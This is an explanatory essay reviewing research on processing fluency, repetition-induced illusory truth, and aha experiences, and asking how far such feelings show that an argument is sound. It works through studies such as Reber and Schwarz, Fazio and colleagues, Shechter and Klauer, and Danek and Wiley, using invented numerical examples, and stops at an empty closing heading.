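# Processing fluency and felt insight as evidence that an argument works

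## Fluency, felt insight and the sense of understanding

People judge arguments partly by how it feels to read them. Someone might read a philosophical argument that nobody is ever responsible for what they do, find no fault in it, and feel that it works. Psychologists have studied the components of this state for decades and have a fairly well-developed account of where such feelings come from and how people use them. Whether the feeling shows that an argument works is a separate question. The feeling could be evidence that the premises are true and the conclusion follows, but it could also be evidence that the author writes well, that the reader already believed the conclusion, or that the reader was well rested. Readers can't easily tell from the feeling which of these is the case.

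### The feelings, and what they might track

Processing fluency is the ease a person experiences in perceiving, reading or understanding something. A recipe in clean type is more fluent than the same recipe in faded handwriting. Unkelbach and Greifeneder, in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, also apply the term to remembering and coming up with ideas. Norbert Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, distinguishes perceptual fluency (how easily the eye or ear identifies what is there) from conceptual fluency (how easily the mind grasps its meaning), but adds that different sources of ease produce similar experiences. This similarity is the main problem with treating fluency as evidence that an argument works, because a reader can tell that a page was easy to read but not as readily whether the typeface or the logic made it easy.

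Felt insight, or the aha experience, is the sudden, pleasant and confident feeling that one has seen the answer or the point. A person might have it on realizing that a baffling crossword clue is a pun. An aha that comes with a wrong answer is a false insight, as when a word fits the squares and seems to fit the clue until a crossing answer rules it out. Felt insight is closely related to fluency, but a reader can get through a smooth page without an aha, or have one after an hour of struggling with a difficult page. Unkelbach and Greifeneder say they believe that much the same model covers both, but they work out the details only for fluency.

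The sense of understanding is the feeling that one grasps how or why something is so. Someone can have this feeling while watching an animation of a sewing machine making a stitch, yet be unable to say afterwards how the lower thread gets through the loop of the upper one. Such a person lacks actual understanding. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) draws on recent philosophy of science to describe actual understanding as a grasp of how facts connect, which enables a person to predict, classify new cases, produce further explanations and pass the understanding on. The sense of understanding, which Nguyen mostly calls "clarity", is the experience that tends to accompany those abilities. It includes the initial feeling when loose pieces seem to fall into place and the longer-lasting pleasure of explaining one thing after another with little effort. Either can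 occur without the abilities.

Readers want these feelings to track whether an argument is good, which logicians divide into validity and soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "Everything with caffeine in it keeps Maria awake, and cola has caffeine in it, so cola keeps Maria awake" is valid. If Maria sleeps well after tea, which also has caffeine in it, the argument is unsound but still valid. By contrast, "Everything with caffeine in it keeps Maria awake, and cola keeps Maria awake, so cola has caffeine in it" is invalid, even though all three statements may be true, because the premises could also be true if cola had no caffeine and its sugar kept her awake.

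These definitions fit deductive arguments, but plenty of philosophy argues by analogy or to the best explanation, where the premises only lend support. We can still ask whether those premises are true and whether they support the conclusion as much as the author claims. A reader who feels that an argument works can't tell from the feeling alone which of these two questions it bears on.

### From a feeling to a verdict

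Many psychologists use feelings-as-information theory here, which Schwarz and Clore first developed for moods in the 1980s. In *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, Schwarz (2010) writes that people treat their feelings as a source of information and use them by the same rules as any other information. Roughly, then, a reader judging an argument would treat their feelings as information about it.

Readers first feel how hard it is to parse sentences and link them, without being aware of the mental work itself, much as people feel hunger but not the level of glucose in their blood (the comparison is Unkelbach and Greifeneder's). They mostly notice ease when it differs from what they expected or from what came just before. So a clear paragraph in a confusing paper should make more of an impression than the same paragraph in a book that is clear throughout.

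On Schwarz's view, people seldom ask what a feeling is about. They assume, without needing to reason consciously, that it is about whatever they are attending to. In his example, Tom feels good when he sees Susan. The feeling may be a response to Susan or to the fine weather, but unless something draws Tom's attention to the weather, he attributes the feeling to her. Schwarz borrows the terms "integral" for a feeling produced by the thing being judged and "incidental" for one produced by something else.

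The reader then attributes the ease to the reasoning, usually without noticing. If the ease actually came from generous margins, or from having met the thesis three times that month, this is misattribution, which means taking a feeling caused by one thing as information about another. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a feeling caused by the argument to something else. Schwarz holds that people stop relying on a feeling once they trace it to an irrelevant source, whether or not they have traced it correctly. So a reader may blame a headache for their difficulty with a step in the argument, and disregard the difficulty, when the step is a non sequitur.

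Last, the reader needs some assumption to get from "reading this was easy" to "this is right", because ease alone doesn't imply correctness. Psychologists call these assumptions lay theories, and people have many of them. *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making* (Schwarz, 2004) describes someone who has to list six outstanding new restaurants in Chicago and struggles after the first two or three. Chicago may have few, or the person may have a poor memory for restaurants, not care about them, be distracted, or hardly know the city. Each explanation fits the difficulty, and accepting one weakens the case for the others.

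An argument may be easy to read because its steps follow from one another. It may also be easy because the reader knows the subject or already agrees, because the author picked charming examples, or because there is very little in it. On this account, the lay theory that readers use to explain the ease depends on the question they are asking. Readers who are wondering whether the author can write will take the ease as a sign of style. If they are wondering whether the argument is right, they will apply something like "what is easy to follow is true". People do rate statements as truer when the print is easier to read.

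Such theories have some basis. Coherent material is easier to take in than material that contradicts itself, as Schwarz points out, and a clash with something the reader already knows tends to slow the reader down. Ease is therefore a usable if imperfect proxy for some of what makes an argument good. But even if coherent texts are easy to read, inferring that a text is coherent because it is easy to read is a mistake of the same form as the second argument about Maria and the cola.

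Knowing about this effect is not enough to correct for it. Readers who suspect that good prose is causing their sense of understanding can discount that feeling, but they cannot tell by how much. Schwarz says that people who correct in this way, with no other information, usually correct too far. They do better when they have something else to judge by, which for an argument means going back over its steps.

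Schwarz also objects to the common reading of the theory that relying on feelings is always a mistake. Experimenters induce incidental feelings because this lets them separate the feeling from the facts about the thing being judged. It does not follow that feelings outside the laboratory are mostly incidental, and Schwarz says that integral feelings provide accurate information. That is fair, but it is less reassuring for arguments, because the information is about the person's own response to the thing. The prose of an argument is part of what the reader responds to, so ease that comes from good prose is in one sense integral, but it has no bearing on whether the premises are true. Even when a feeling is integral, judging its value as evidence requires knowing how often it occurs with good arguments and how often with bad ones.

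### How much the feeling tells the reader

Unkelbach and Greifeneder treat fluency as a cue in the psychologist Egon Brunswik's sense, meaning something a person has direct access to and uses to infer something they don't. Cues vary in reliability. An object that partly hides another is always the nearer of the two, while a denser-looking texture usually indicates greater distance but is affected by other things too. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think it is appropriate to call fluency a "bias" when people rely on it more or less heavily than its reliability warrants.

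For a feeling that is either present or absent, the likelihood ratio is a simple measure of how closely the feeling tracks an argument's soundness. The ratio is how often the feeling occurs with sound arguments divided by how often it occurs with unsound ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader meets 100 arguments, of which 20 are sound. The feeling that the argument works comes with 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. So 16 sound arguments and 32 unsound ones feel right. The feeling raises the probability that an argument is sound from 20% to 33%, but two out of three arguments that feel right are still unsound. Now suppose that writers polish the unsound arguments until 80% of them also feel right. The likelihood ratio falls to 1. Eighty arguments now feel right and 16 of them are sound, so the feeling no longer raises the probability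 above 20%.

| Invented example | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels right, before polishing | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Does not feel right, before polishing | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| Feels right, after polishing | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Does not feel right, after polishing | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The polishing doesn't change the sound arguments or how they feel to read. All the damage comes from a change in the other arguments, so a reader can't work out the ratio of sound to unsound arguments from how one argument feels. A less obvious loss is that a lack of conviction is no longer evidence either way. Before the polishing, an argument that failed to feel right was sound only 4 times in 52, so a lack of conviction was quite good evidence against it.

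The ratio can also drop below 1. If authors kept going until 90% of the unsound arguments felt right, the feeling would count slightly against an argument, because only 16 of the 88 arguments that felt right (18%) would be sound. Unkelbach and Greifeneder give a similar example from crime fiction. Someone reading a first crime novel clearly feels that X is guilty, but has heard that crime writers plant obvious clues to mislead, and so concludes that X is innocent. Someone who has read many crime novels doesn't need to make that inference, because X simply feels innocent.

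The proportion of sound arguments in what one reads also matters, independently of the ratio. Multiplying the odds that an argument is sound by the ratio gives the odds that it is sound if it feels right. Odds of 1 to 4, times 2, make 1 to 2. If 60 of the 100 arguments had been sound, the same ratio of 2 would have made 75% of those that feel right sound. With a ratio of 1, the figure would be 60%, and a reader who went by feel would be right more often than not, but only because most of the arguments were sound. Nguyen summarises an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach which concludes that fluency is a good guide where true statements outnumber false ones, and a better one as the proportion of true statements rises. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday facts, but less so in philosophy, where the arguments on a disputed question point in opposite directions and cannot all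 be sound.

### Where little corrects the reader afterwards

A reader who knew the ratio could allow for it. Nobody knows it exactly, but people can learn roughly what it is from feedback. On Unkelbach and Greifeneder's account, a juror learns a little about how well ease indicates truth in court when she finds testimony easy to follow, believes it, and later finds out from other evidence that the witness was truthful. Readers of crime novels get similar feedback from the last chapter, and crossword solvers get it from crossing letters.

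Later evidence rarely settles philosophical questions. No experiment or outcome shows whether people are responsible for what they do, so a reader who accepted a bad argument about responsibility at twenty may still feel that it works at sixty. Nguyen contrasts this with engineering, where bridges keep falling down if the theory behind them is wrong, whereas moral and aesthetic reasoning can go systematically wrong without any such event to reveal the error.

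Correction in philosophy comes mostly from other people, who produce a counterexample or write the argument out in symbols and find a missing step. Formalising an argument can settle whether it is valid, but premises are harder to check. Philosophers often test a premise by asking whether it seems true, and *Affectivism about intuitions* suggests that intuitions are themselves feelings of this kind, emotional experiences that fluency may help produce. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for this is preliminary. If the view is right, though, a reader who returns to a premise and finds that it still seems true may only be consulting the same feeling again.

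A reader who finds an argument clear may never go back to check it. Nguyen's main suggestion is that people use the sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough, so they keep inquiring while they are confused and stop once things seem clear. This is a reasonable habit for people with limited time, but the feeling can stop them before they do the checking that would have exposed a fault. "I found no fault" and "it felt right" are then not independent evidence, because the feeling partly explains why the search was short. Nguyen presents the suggestion as a supposition that needs more empirical work, and supports it mainly by arguing that it would explain a good deal. The philosopher J. D. Trout, whom Nguyen discusses, thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling and judge a theory by whether it predicts well. Nguyen allows that this may be the right ideal for long projects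 in science and philosophy, though not for daily life. Trout's advice is hard to follow in a subject whose theories make few predictions.

Nguyen is mainly concerned with manipulators, who have an advantage over honest authors because they can design for clarity without having to be accurate. The polishing in the invented example doesn't require a manipulator. An author who sincerely believes an unsound argument can also make it clearer without making it sound, by revising it until friends stop frowning at the third paragraph. People often say that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. If readers recognise it by feel, the truth of that claim depends on how much authors have revised in this way.

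## Easy-to-read and repeated claims

Revising an argument usually changes both what it claims and how easily it reads, so it is hard to tell which change persuaded the reader. With single sentences, experimenters can change how easy the text is to read without changing the claim. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, did this by varying the colour of text on a white background. Blue and red were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue were somewhat harder. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and asked them whether each was true. Sixteen statements named well-known cities and sixteen named obscure ones, and half of those about obscure cities were false.

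The students judged the less legible statements true at chance level, and the more legible ones true significantly more often. The effect was small, with the averages for the two sets of colours about 13% of a standard deviation apart (d ≈ 0.13). Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer, which is a broad conclusion to draw from city names in coloured type. Probably few of the students knew where Osorno is, and they had to answer anyway, so even a slight feeling could sway a guess. Legible type might matter much less when readers have other grounds for judging an argument.

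The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where a city is, so ease of reading that comes from colour has a likelihood ratio of 1. If half the statements are false and the colours are random, a student who says "true" more often to the easy-to-read blue ones will get more of the true statements right and about as many more of the false ones wrong, so her score stays the same on average. Her score will tend to fall if someone chooses the colours and prints the false statements in blue.

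Rhyme had a similar effect in an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, described in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010). People rated sayings as more accurate when they rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when they didn't ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly"). In this example, though, the rhyming version is also the familiar one.

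### Repetition

Psychologists have studied repetition much more than colour or rhyme. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino played people forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947"), and had them rate the truth of each on a seven-point scale. In a later session the same people rated another forty, including twenty repeats. They rated the repeats as truer than the new statements, whether or not the repeats were true. This tendency is called the illusory truth effect.

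People could sensibly believe a repeated statement if they remember hearing it elsewhere and infer that somebody else believes it. But Reber and Unkelbach point out that repetition also has this effect with statements people don't recognise, where ease is the likelier explanation. They cite an experiment by Begg and colleagues, whose participants knew that one voice spoke only truths and another only falsehoods. The participants later judged statements from the lying voice true more often than statements they had never heard. Apparently they had forgotten which voice made the statements, but the statements still felt easy to process.

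In the largest survey of this research, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is a difference in standard deviations, much like d. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of this size would add a little over half a point.

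That figure is much less certain than the existence of the effect. It includes a correction for the tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects, which suggests that small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Ye and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Information* that the pooled effect was 0.57 before the correction. They also had to estimate many statistics missing from the original articles, although other reasonable estimates only moved the result between 0.35 and 0.44. Of the 182 studies, 139 raised some concern about bias, mostly because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but the effects they reported didn't differ significantly from those in the other studies.

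The size of the effect depends mainly on what people do and learn when they first encounter the statement. The first three rows of the table group the studies by task, and the last three by whether people got some indication of whether the statement was true, such as a label, a reliable or unreliable source, or later feedback.

| At the first meeting | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
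|---|---|---|---|
| People only read or hear the statement | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| They do an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it is | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| They judge whether it is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| They get a sign that it is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| They get no sign either way | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| They get a sign that it is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

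Judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it removes most of the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues suggest that this makes people recall what they know and rely less on ease later, although the protection seems to wear off after about two days. A general warning that some statements may be false made no detectable difference, whether it came before people first saw the statements or before the final rating. Information about the particular statement worked better. When participants learned after the first phase that a statement was false, repetition lowered their ratings considerably (g = −0.90), though this estimate comes from only seven effects. Simple "false" labels did not produce a similar reduction in the five effects available.

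Repetition increased belief in false statements (0.33) about as much as in true ones (0.46), and the difference was not significant. Experimenters decide which statements to repeat, so repetition couldn't have helped their participants tell true from false. Outside the laboratory, people might repeat true statements more often than false ones, and any defence of relying on ease to judge truth has to depend on something like that.

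### Why a change in ease matters more than its level

Whittlesea and Williams tested memory for real words, made-up words that are easy to say, such as HENSION, and awkward ones, such as STOFWUS. Participants read a list and later had to say which items had been on it. They read real words fastest, but the easy made-up words produced the most false memories. If ease alone made items feel familiar, the real words should have produced the most. The result fits the idea that people mostly notice ease when they don't expect it. On this account, HENSION is surprisingly easy to read for a nonsense word, and readers attribute the surprise to having seen it before.

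Hansen and colleagues, cited by Reber and Unkelbach, found that ease of processing affected judgments of truth especially strongly when an easy statement followed a run of moderately easy ones.

An experiment can miss the effect of legibility on belief if each participant sees only one colour of text. Suppose one group reads only blue statements, which are easy to read, and another reads only yellow ones, which are harder. Each group soon gets used to its colour, so no one meets a statement that is easier or harder to read than the last. The two groups may give the same average ratings, even though a person who saw both colours would have favoured the blue. A researcher might then conclude that legibility doesn't affect belief, when the design had removed the contrast that makes people notice it.

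Some individual studies have found smaller effects of repetition when each participant sees only one kind of item. In the data that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.38 when participants saw both old and new statements and 0.17 when they saw only one kind. The second figure comes from five effects, and its interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is compatible with no effect and with one larger than usual. The contrast explanation is plausible, but these numbers give it little support.

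### Does knowing better help?

Most of these experiments use statements that few participants could verify, but repetition also makes statements seem truer when people know better. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) reports this result, which contradicts psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition works only on statements people can't verify. Fazio and colleagues estimated what their participants knew from published norms and from a knowledge check after the experiment.

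They then compared two models of how a person reaches an answer. Both use the same three probabilities. K is the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the probability that ease decides her answer, and G is the probability that she says "true" when she guesses.

In the fluency-first model, she says "true" with probability F and never consults her knowledge. Otherwise she searches her memory, answers correctly if she finds something, and guesses if she doesn't. In the knowledge-first model she searches her memory at the start, and ease can affect her answer only if the search fails. The probability that she calls a false statement true is therefore:

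- fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G
- knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Repetition raises F. In this invented example, F rises from 0.1 to 0.3. G is 0.5, and K is 0.9 for statements the person knows about and 0 for the rest. The table gives the probability that she answers "true" to a new statement and to a repeated one.

| Invented example | Fluency first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
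| Knows nothing about it | 55% → 65% | 55% → 65% |
| Knows that it is true | 95.5% → 96.5% | 95.5% → 96.5% |
| Knows that it is false | 14.5% → 33.5% | 5.5% → 6.5% |

The two models make different predictions only for claims that people already know are false. If people first consider how easy a claim is to process, repeating a known falsehood should have its full effect on whether they believe it. If they first check the claim against what they know, repetition should have almost no effect.

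Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. In Fazio and colleagues' version of that model, many combinations of F and G gave identical predictions, so no data could determine the values of F and G. The model also assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally well for true and false statements. Shechter and Klauer think that retrieval is harder for false statements. Someone who reads that nocturnal desert animals sleep at night has to remember that they sleep by day and then notice that the two don't match. After Shechter and Klauer allowed for both points, neither model fitted seven existing datasets clearly better than the other.

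They therefore ran an experiment with blatant falsehoods as well as plausible ones. Online participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements, half of them repeats, as true or false. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly, even in a version which assumed that repetition adds less fluency to implausible statements.

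The second experiment is harder to interpret. Before each statement, German students read either a helpful cue or an irrelevant one. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful cue was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful cues made the students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, which is the opposite of what both models predict. The knowledge-first model fitted the data better than the other model, but both fitted poorly by the test that Shechter and Klauer use.

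The evidence that knowledge comes first thus rests mainly on one experiment with statements that hardly anyone would believe, and repetition made even those seem slightly more true. Shechter and Klauer reply that an unusual test may be the only way to separate two theories that agree about ordinary cases. That seems right, but it also means the dispute matters less for ordinary cases. Readers seldom simply know that a philosophical premise such as "nobody is responsible for what they could not have avoided" is false. K is then close to zero, and both models explain the answer by ease and guessing. Neither model covers a reader who works out an answer by reasoning.

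### Repeating weak and strong arguments

Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, gave people arguments to consider. Repetition had increased agreement with weak arguments in one earlier study and reduced it in another. Moons and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how carefully people thought about the arguments.

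In their first experiment, 39 women at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read arguments for introducing comprehensive exams, a proposal that ran against their views. Some read that their own university was considering the exams. The others read that a distant university was, and that the decision would not affect them. Each participant saw either weak or strong arguments for six seconds each, then rated her agreement with four she had seen once before and four new ones. In the second experiment, 52 participants each saw both weak and strong arguments. The table gives average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 7 in the first experiment and 1 to 6 in the second.

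| Motivation and arguments | Experiment 1: new | Experiment 1: repeated | Experiment 2: new | Experiment 2: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low motivation, weak and strong together | 3.78 | 4.57 | 3.37 | 3.84 |
| High motivation, strong arguments | 4.32 | 5.17 | 3.85 | 4.15 |
| High motivation, weak arguments | 3.34 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.21 |

Students with little at stake agreed more with an argument if they had read it once before, and the increase was similar for weak and strong arguments. Among students with something at stake, an earlier reading increased agreement only with strong arguments, and the small changes for weak ones were not significant. In the first experiment, repetition widened the gap in these students' agreement with strong and weak arguments from about one point to about two.

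Moons and colleagues explain this by two influences, familiarity and a controlled assessment of the content, and estimate each from people's answers. Let C be the probability that a person's assessment of the content decides her answer, and F the probability that familiarity makes her agree when her assessment doesn't decide it. She then agrees with strong arguments with probability C + F(1 − C) and with weak ones with probability F(1 − C), so C is the difference between the two. If someone agrees with 60% of the strong arguments and 40% of the weak ones, C is 0.2 and F is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. In the second experiment, having something at stake raised C from 0.16 to 0.32, while repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67 and had no detectable effect on C.

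These equations have the same structure as the knowledge-first model. They assume that familiarity has no influence once people have decided based on content, so the estimates can't be evidence that people consider content before familiarity. The averages in the table don't depend on that assumption, but the samples were small. In the second experiment, the motivated students gained different amounts from repetition with strong and weak arguments, but the difference was just short of significance (p = .07). In the first experiment, the students with little at stake separated strong arguments from weak ones as well as the others did, with average gaps of 1.67 and 1.47 points, so it is odd to say that they were paying less attention to content.

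A larger problem is that a "strong" argument in this study need not be a good one. Moons and colleagues follow the usual practice in persuasion research and call an argument strong if it produces favourable thoughts when people consider it. They confirmed in a pilot test that the strong arguments were more compelling than the weak ones. An invalid argument would count as strong if most people missed its fault. So thinking harder protected the students from arguments whose faults students could spot. If the fault is hard to find, these results suggest that careful readers will probably agree with the argument more the second time.

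### When it is reasonable to rely on ease

Reber and Unkelbach defend, within limits, judging whether a statement is true by how easy it is to process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. Reber and Unkelbach adopt a weaker version of this standard, requiring only that a person who judges statements by their ease does better than chance. They use Bayes' theorem to argue that she will if most of the statements she has met are true.

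Suppose a person has to judge 1,000 statements, half of them true. She has seen 200 of them before, 140 true and 60 false. Of those 200, 80% feel easy to read. So do 30% of the other 800, because they are short or clearly printed.

The statements that feel easy include 80% of the 140 true ones she has met and 30% of the 360 true ones she hasn't, or 112 + 108 = 220. They also include 80% of the 60 false ones she has met and 30% of the 440 false ones she hasn't, or 48 + 132 = 180. So 55% of the statements that feel easy are true. If she calls every easy statement true and every other statement false, she will be right about 220 true statements and 320 false ones, or 54% of the total.

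More generally, let m be the number of statements she has met and p the proportion of those that are true, and let a and b be the proportions of met and unmet statements that feel easy. With equal numbers of true and false statements to judge, the easy true ones outnumber the easy false ones by

(a − b) × m × (2p − 1).

Here that is 0.5 × 200 × 0.4 = 40. A statement is easier to process if you have seen it before, so a is larger than b, and the result then depends only on whether p is above one half.

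| Share of met statements that are true | Share of easy statements that are true | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | 46% |

If most of what she has read is false, ease is evidence against a statement, and she would do better to reverse her rule. Even in the favourable case, 54% is modest. It would meet Reber and Unkelbach's standard if it held up over enough judgments, but few people would want to accept a theory of responsibility on that basis.

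The example also depends on half of the 1,000 statements being true. Suppose instead that 700 are true and that the 200 she has met are a fair sample, with 140 true and 60 false as before. Then 70% of both the easy and the difficult statements are true. Her rule gets only 46% right overall, because most of the statements she rejects are true, while calling everything true would get 70% right. Ease is evidence of truth only if a true statement is more likely to reach her than a false one.

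For many everyday facts, claims that are repeated often are probably more likely to be true. Most people who mention which country Osorno is in will name the right one, while mistakes are spread over many others. Repetition doesn't favor the truth in this way when a philosophical claim is contested, because its supporters and opponents both repeat their views. How often a reader has come across "free will is an illusion" depends a good deal on who her teachers were.

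People can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In an experiment by Unkelbach, one group practised on statements that were false when printed in an easy-to-read colour ("Aluminum is heavier than gold") and true when printed in a hard-to-read one. When they then judged statements whose truth they didn't know, they rated the hard-to-read ones true more often. People trained this way also became suspicious of statements they had seen before, though the training had used colour, not repetition. Reber and Unkelbach infer that people also learn their usual trust in ease, from surroundings in which easy statements are mostly true.

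Unkelbach's participants could learn this because they already knew that gold is heavier than aluminium. Merely seeing many false statements doesn't seem to have the same result. In the experiments that Ye and colleagues pooled, the proportion of true statements ranged from none to all, and it made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition.

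## Aha experiences with true and false ideas

Because puzzles have known answers, psychologists can count how often an aha comes with a right answer and how often with a wrong one. Nobody can do this for arguments about responsibility. In Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, the psychologist Carola Salvi points out that people tend to report the insights that worked and neglect the others, so famous discoveries are a poor substitute for these counts.

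### How often a sudden answer is right

In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments using puzzles such as anagrams and rebuses (arrangements of words or pictures that stand for a common phrase). Participants said whether each answer had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. Sudden answers were right more often in all four experiments. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports that 93.7% of insight answers and 78.3% of analytic answers were correct, with 15 seconds allowed for each puzzle.

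*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* makes the same comparison for three harder puzzles, with more than 400 participants. In a compound remote associates puzzle, the solver sees three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and has to find a fourth that forms a compound with each ("apple"). In the other two puzzles, TriBond and LocBond, the answer also has to satisfy several clues at once.

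| Puzzle | Right with insight | Right with analysis | Likelihood ratio, if half the answers were insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues' figures | 93.7% | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| Compound remote associates | 63.4% | 37.6% | 1.7 |
| TriBond | 38.1% | 18.9% | 1.5 |
| LocBond | 63.4% | 33.8% | 1.8 |

The percentages give the chance that an answer is right if it came with an insight. A likelihood ratio instead compares how often right and wrong answers come with an insight, and it depends on what share of all answers were insights. If half were, and the averages for the compound puzzles described one pool of 200 answers, 63.4 of the 100 insights would be right, and so would 37.6 of the 100 analytic answers. Insights would then make up 63% of the 101 right answers and 37% of the 99 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio would be 2.1 if only 30% of all answers were insights, and 1.4 if 70%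 were.

So an aha is evidence that an answer is right, about as strong as the feeling in the invented example of the 100 arguments. But if the puzzle is hard enough, an answer that comes with an aha still isn't likely to be right. Most of the TriBond answers that came with an aha were wrong.

Salvi and colleagues think sudden answers are more often correct because an insight reaches consciousness only when unconscious work on the puzzle is complete, so people get the whole answer or nothing. Someone working step by step always has a partial answer, and may offer it as a guess when time runs short. In support of this, they found that analysis produced more wrong answers relative to timeouts than insight did. But if hurried guesses explain the difference in accuracy, some of it is due to the deadline. A reader checking an argument line by line can take as long as they need, so these experiments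 don't show that an aha is better evidence than an unhurried check.

*Insight Is Not in the Problem* reports that ahas are also linked to accuracy on problems that psychologists don't classify as insight problems. That research couldn't establish whether the feeling simply accompanies right answers or whether people who have it solve problems in a different and better way. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, mention that some researchers suspect the link depends on the puzzles chosen for the laboratory and may not hold outside it. A good puzzle has one answer that fits all the clues, so an answer that fits is usually right. But incompatible theories of responsibility can each fit the cases that their authors picked.

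### Wrong answers that feel right

Researchers used to discard wrong answers, which made it hard to learn what a false insight feels like. Danek and Wiley (2017) kept them in *What about False Insights?* They showed 70 students short videos of magic tricks and asked how the magician had done each one. The students used sliding scales from 0 to 100 to rate, for every solution, whether they had had an aha experience, how pleasant and how sudden the moment was, and how certain they were. Nobody told them whether they were right. They offered 1,778 solutions, of which 654 were correct.

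| Average rating (0 to 100) | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Aha | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| Pleasure | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| Suddenness | 55.7 | 47.2 |
| Certainty | 70.6 | 56.1 |

Correct solutions felt better on average on every scale, but a student who has just thought of a solution has only that one feeling to go on. Of the 1,124 incorrect solutions, 417 (37%) got an aha rating above the average for correct ones. If half of the 654 correct solutions were also above that average, then 327 correct solutions and 417 incorrect ones came with a strong aha, and solutions with a strong aha were wrong more often than not. Correct solutions would outnumber incorrect ones in this group only if at least 64% of them were above their own average. Part of the reason is that most of the students' solutions to the magic tricks were incorrect. Danek and Wiley had also asked them to type in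 ideas they weren't sure of, and counted a solution as incorrect if it left out a key element, so some of these "false" insights were partly right.

Danek and Wiley suggest that false insights feel different in kind from true ones, because surprise predicted the aha rating only for incorrect solutions and relief only for correct ones. The evidence for this is thin. With the other feelings held constant, each extra point of surprise went with 0.11 more points of aha for incorrect solutions and 0.06 more for correct ones. The first figure was significant and the second just missed (p = .061), but with standard errors of 0.03 each, the two could easily differ by chance. Danek and Wiley also cite an analysis of 674 people by Webb and colleagues in which surprising solutions were less often right, so the idea may have some merit, though a reader still couldn't do much with it.

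Confidence seems to be a better guide than the aha to whether a solution is correct. Moroshkina and colleagues had 160 Russian speakers solve rebuses, such as the word for "knowledge" with a gap in the middle, which stands for "a gap in one's knowledge". On seven-point scales, participants' aha ratings averaged 3.67 for their correct solutions and 2.66 for their incorrect ones. Their confidence ratings averaged 6.00 and 2.98, a difference three times as large. The confidence ratings may reflect checking, since a person who has thought of a phrase can look at the rebus again and see whether every part of it makes sense.

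The same experiment hints at what happens when people with a false insight see the right answer. After each attempt, participants saw the correct solution and said whether theirs matched. In 269 trials, about 3% of the total, they said that a wrong answer matched. These answers had an average aha rating of 3.29, against 2.44 for the wrong answers that participants admitted were wrong. Participants rated their aha experience before they saw the correct solution, so refusing to admit an error can't have caused the higher ratings. Moroshkina and colleagues relate this to the idea that people use an aha to select the best idea. Another possibility is that some wrong answers were close to the right one, which would probably make them feel better and also make them easier to pass off as correct.

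These people had the correct phrase on the screen. But if someone has an aha experience about free will and a colleague then tells her she is mistaken, she has only the colleague's argument to compare her idea with.

### Producing false insights on purpose

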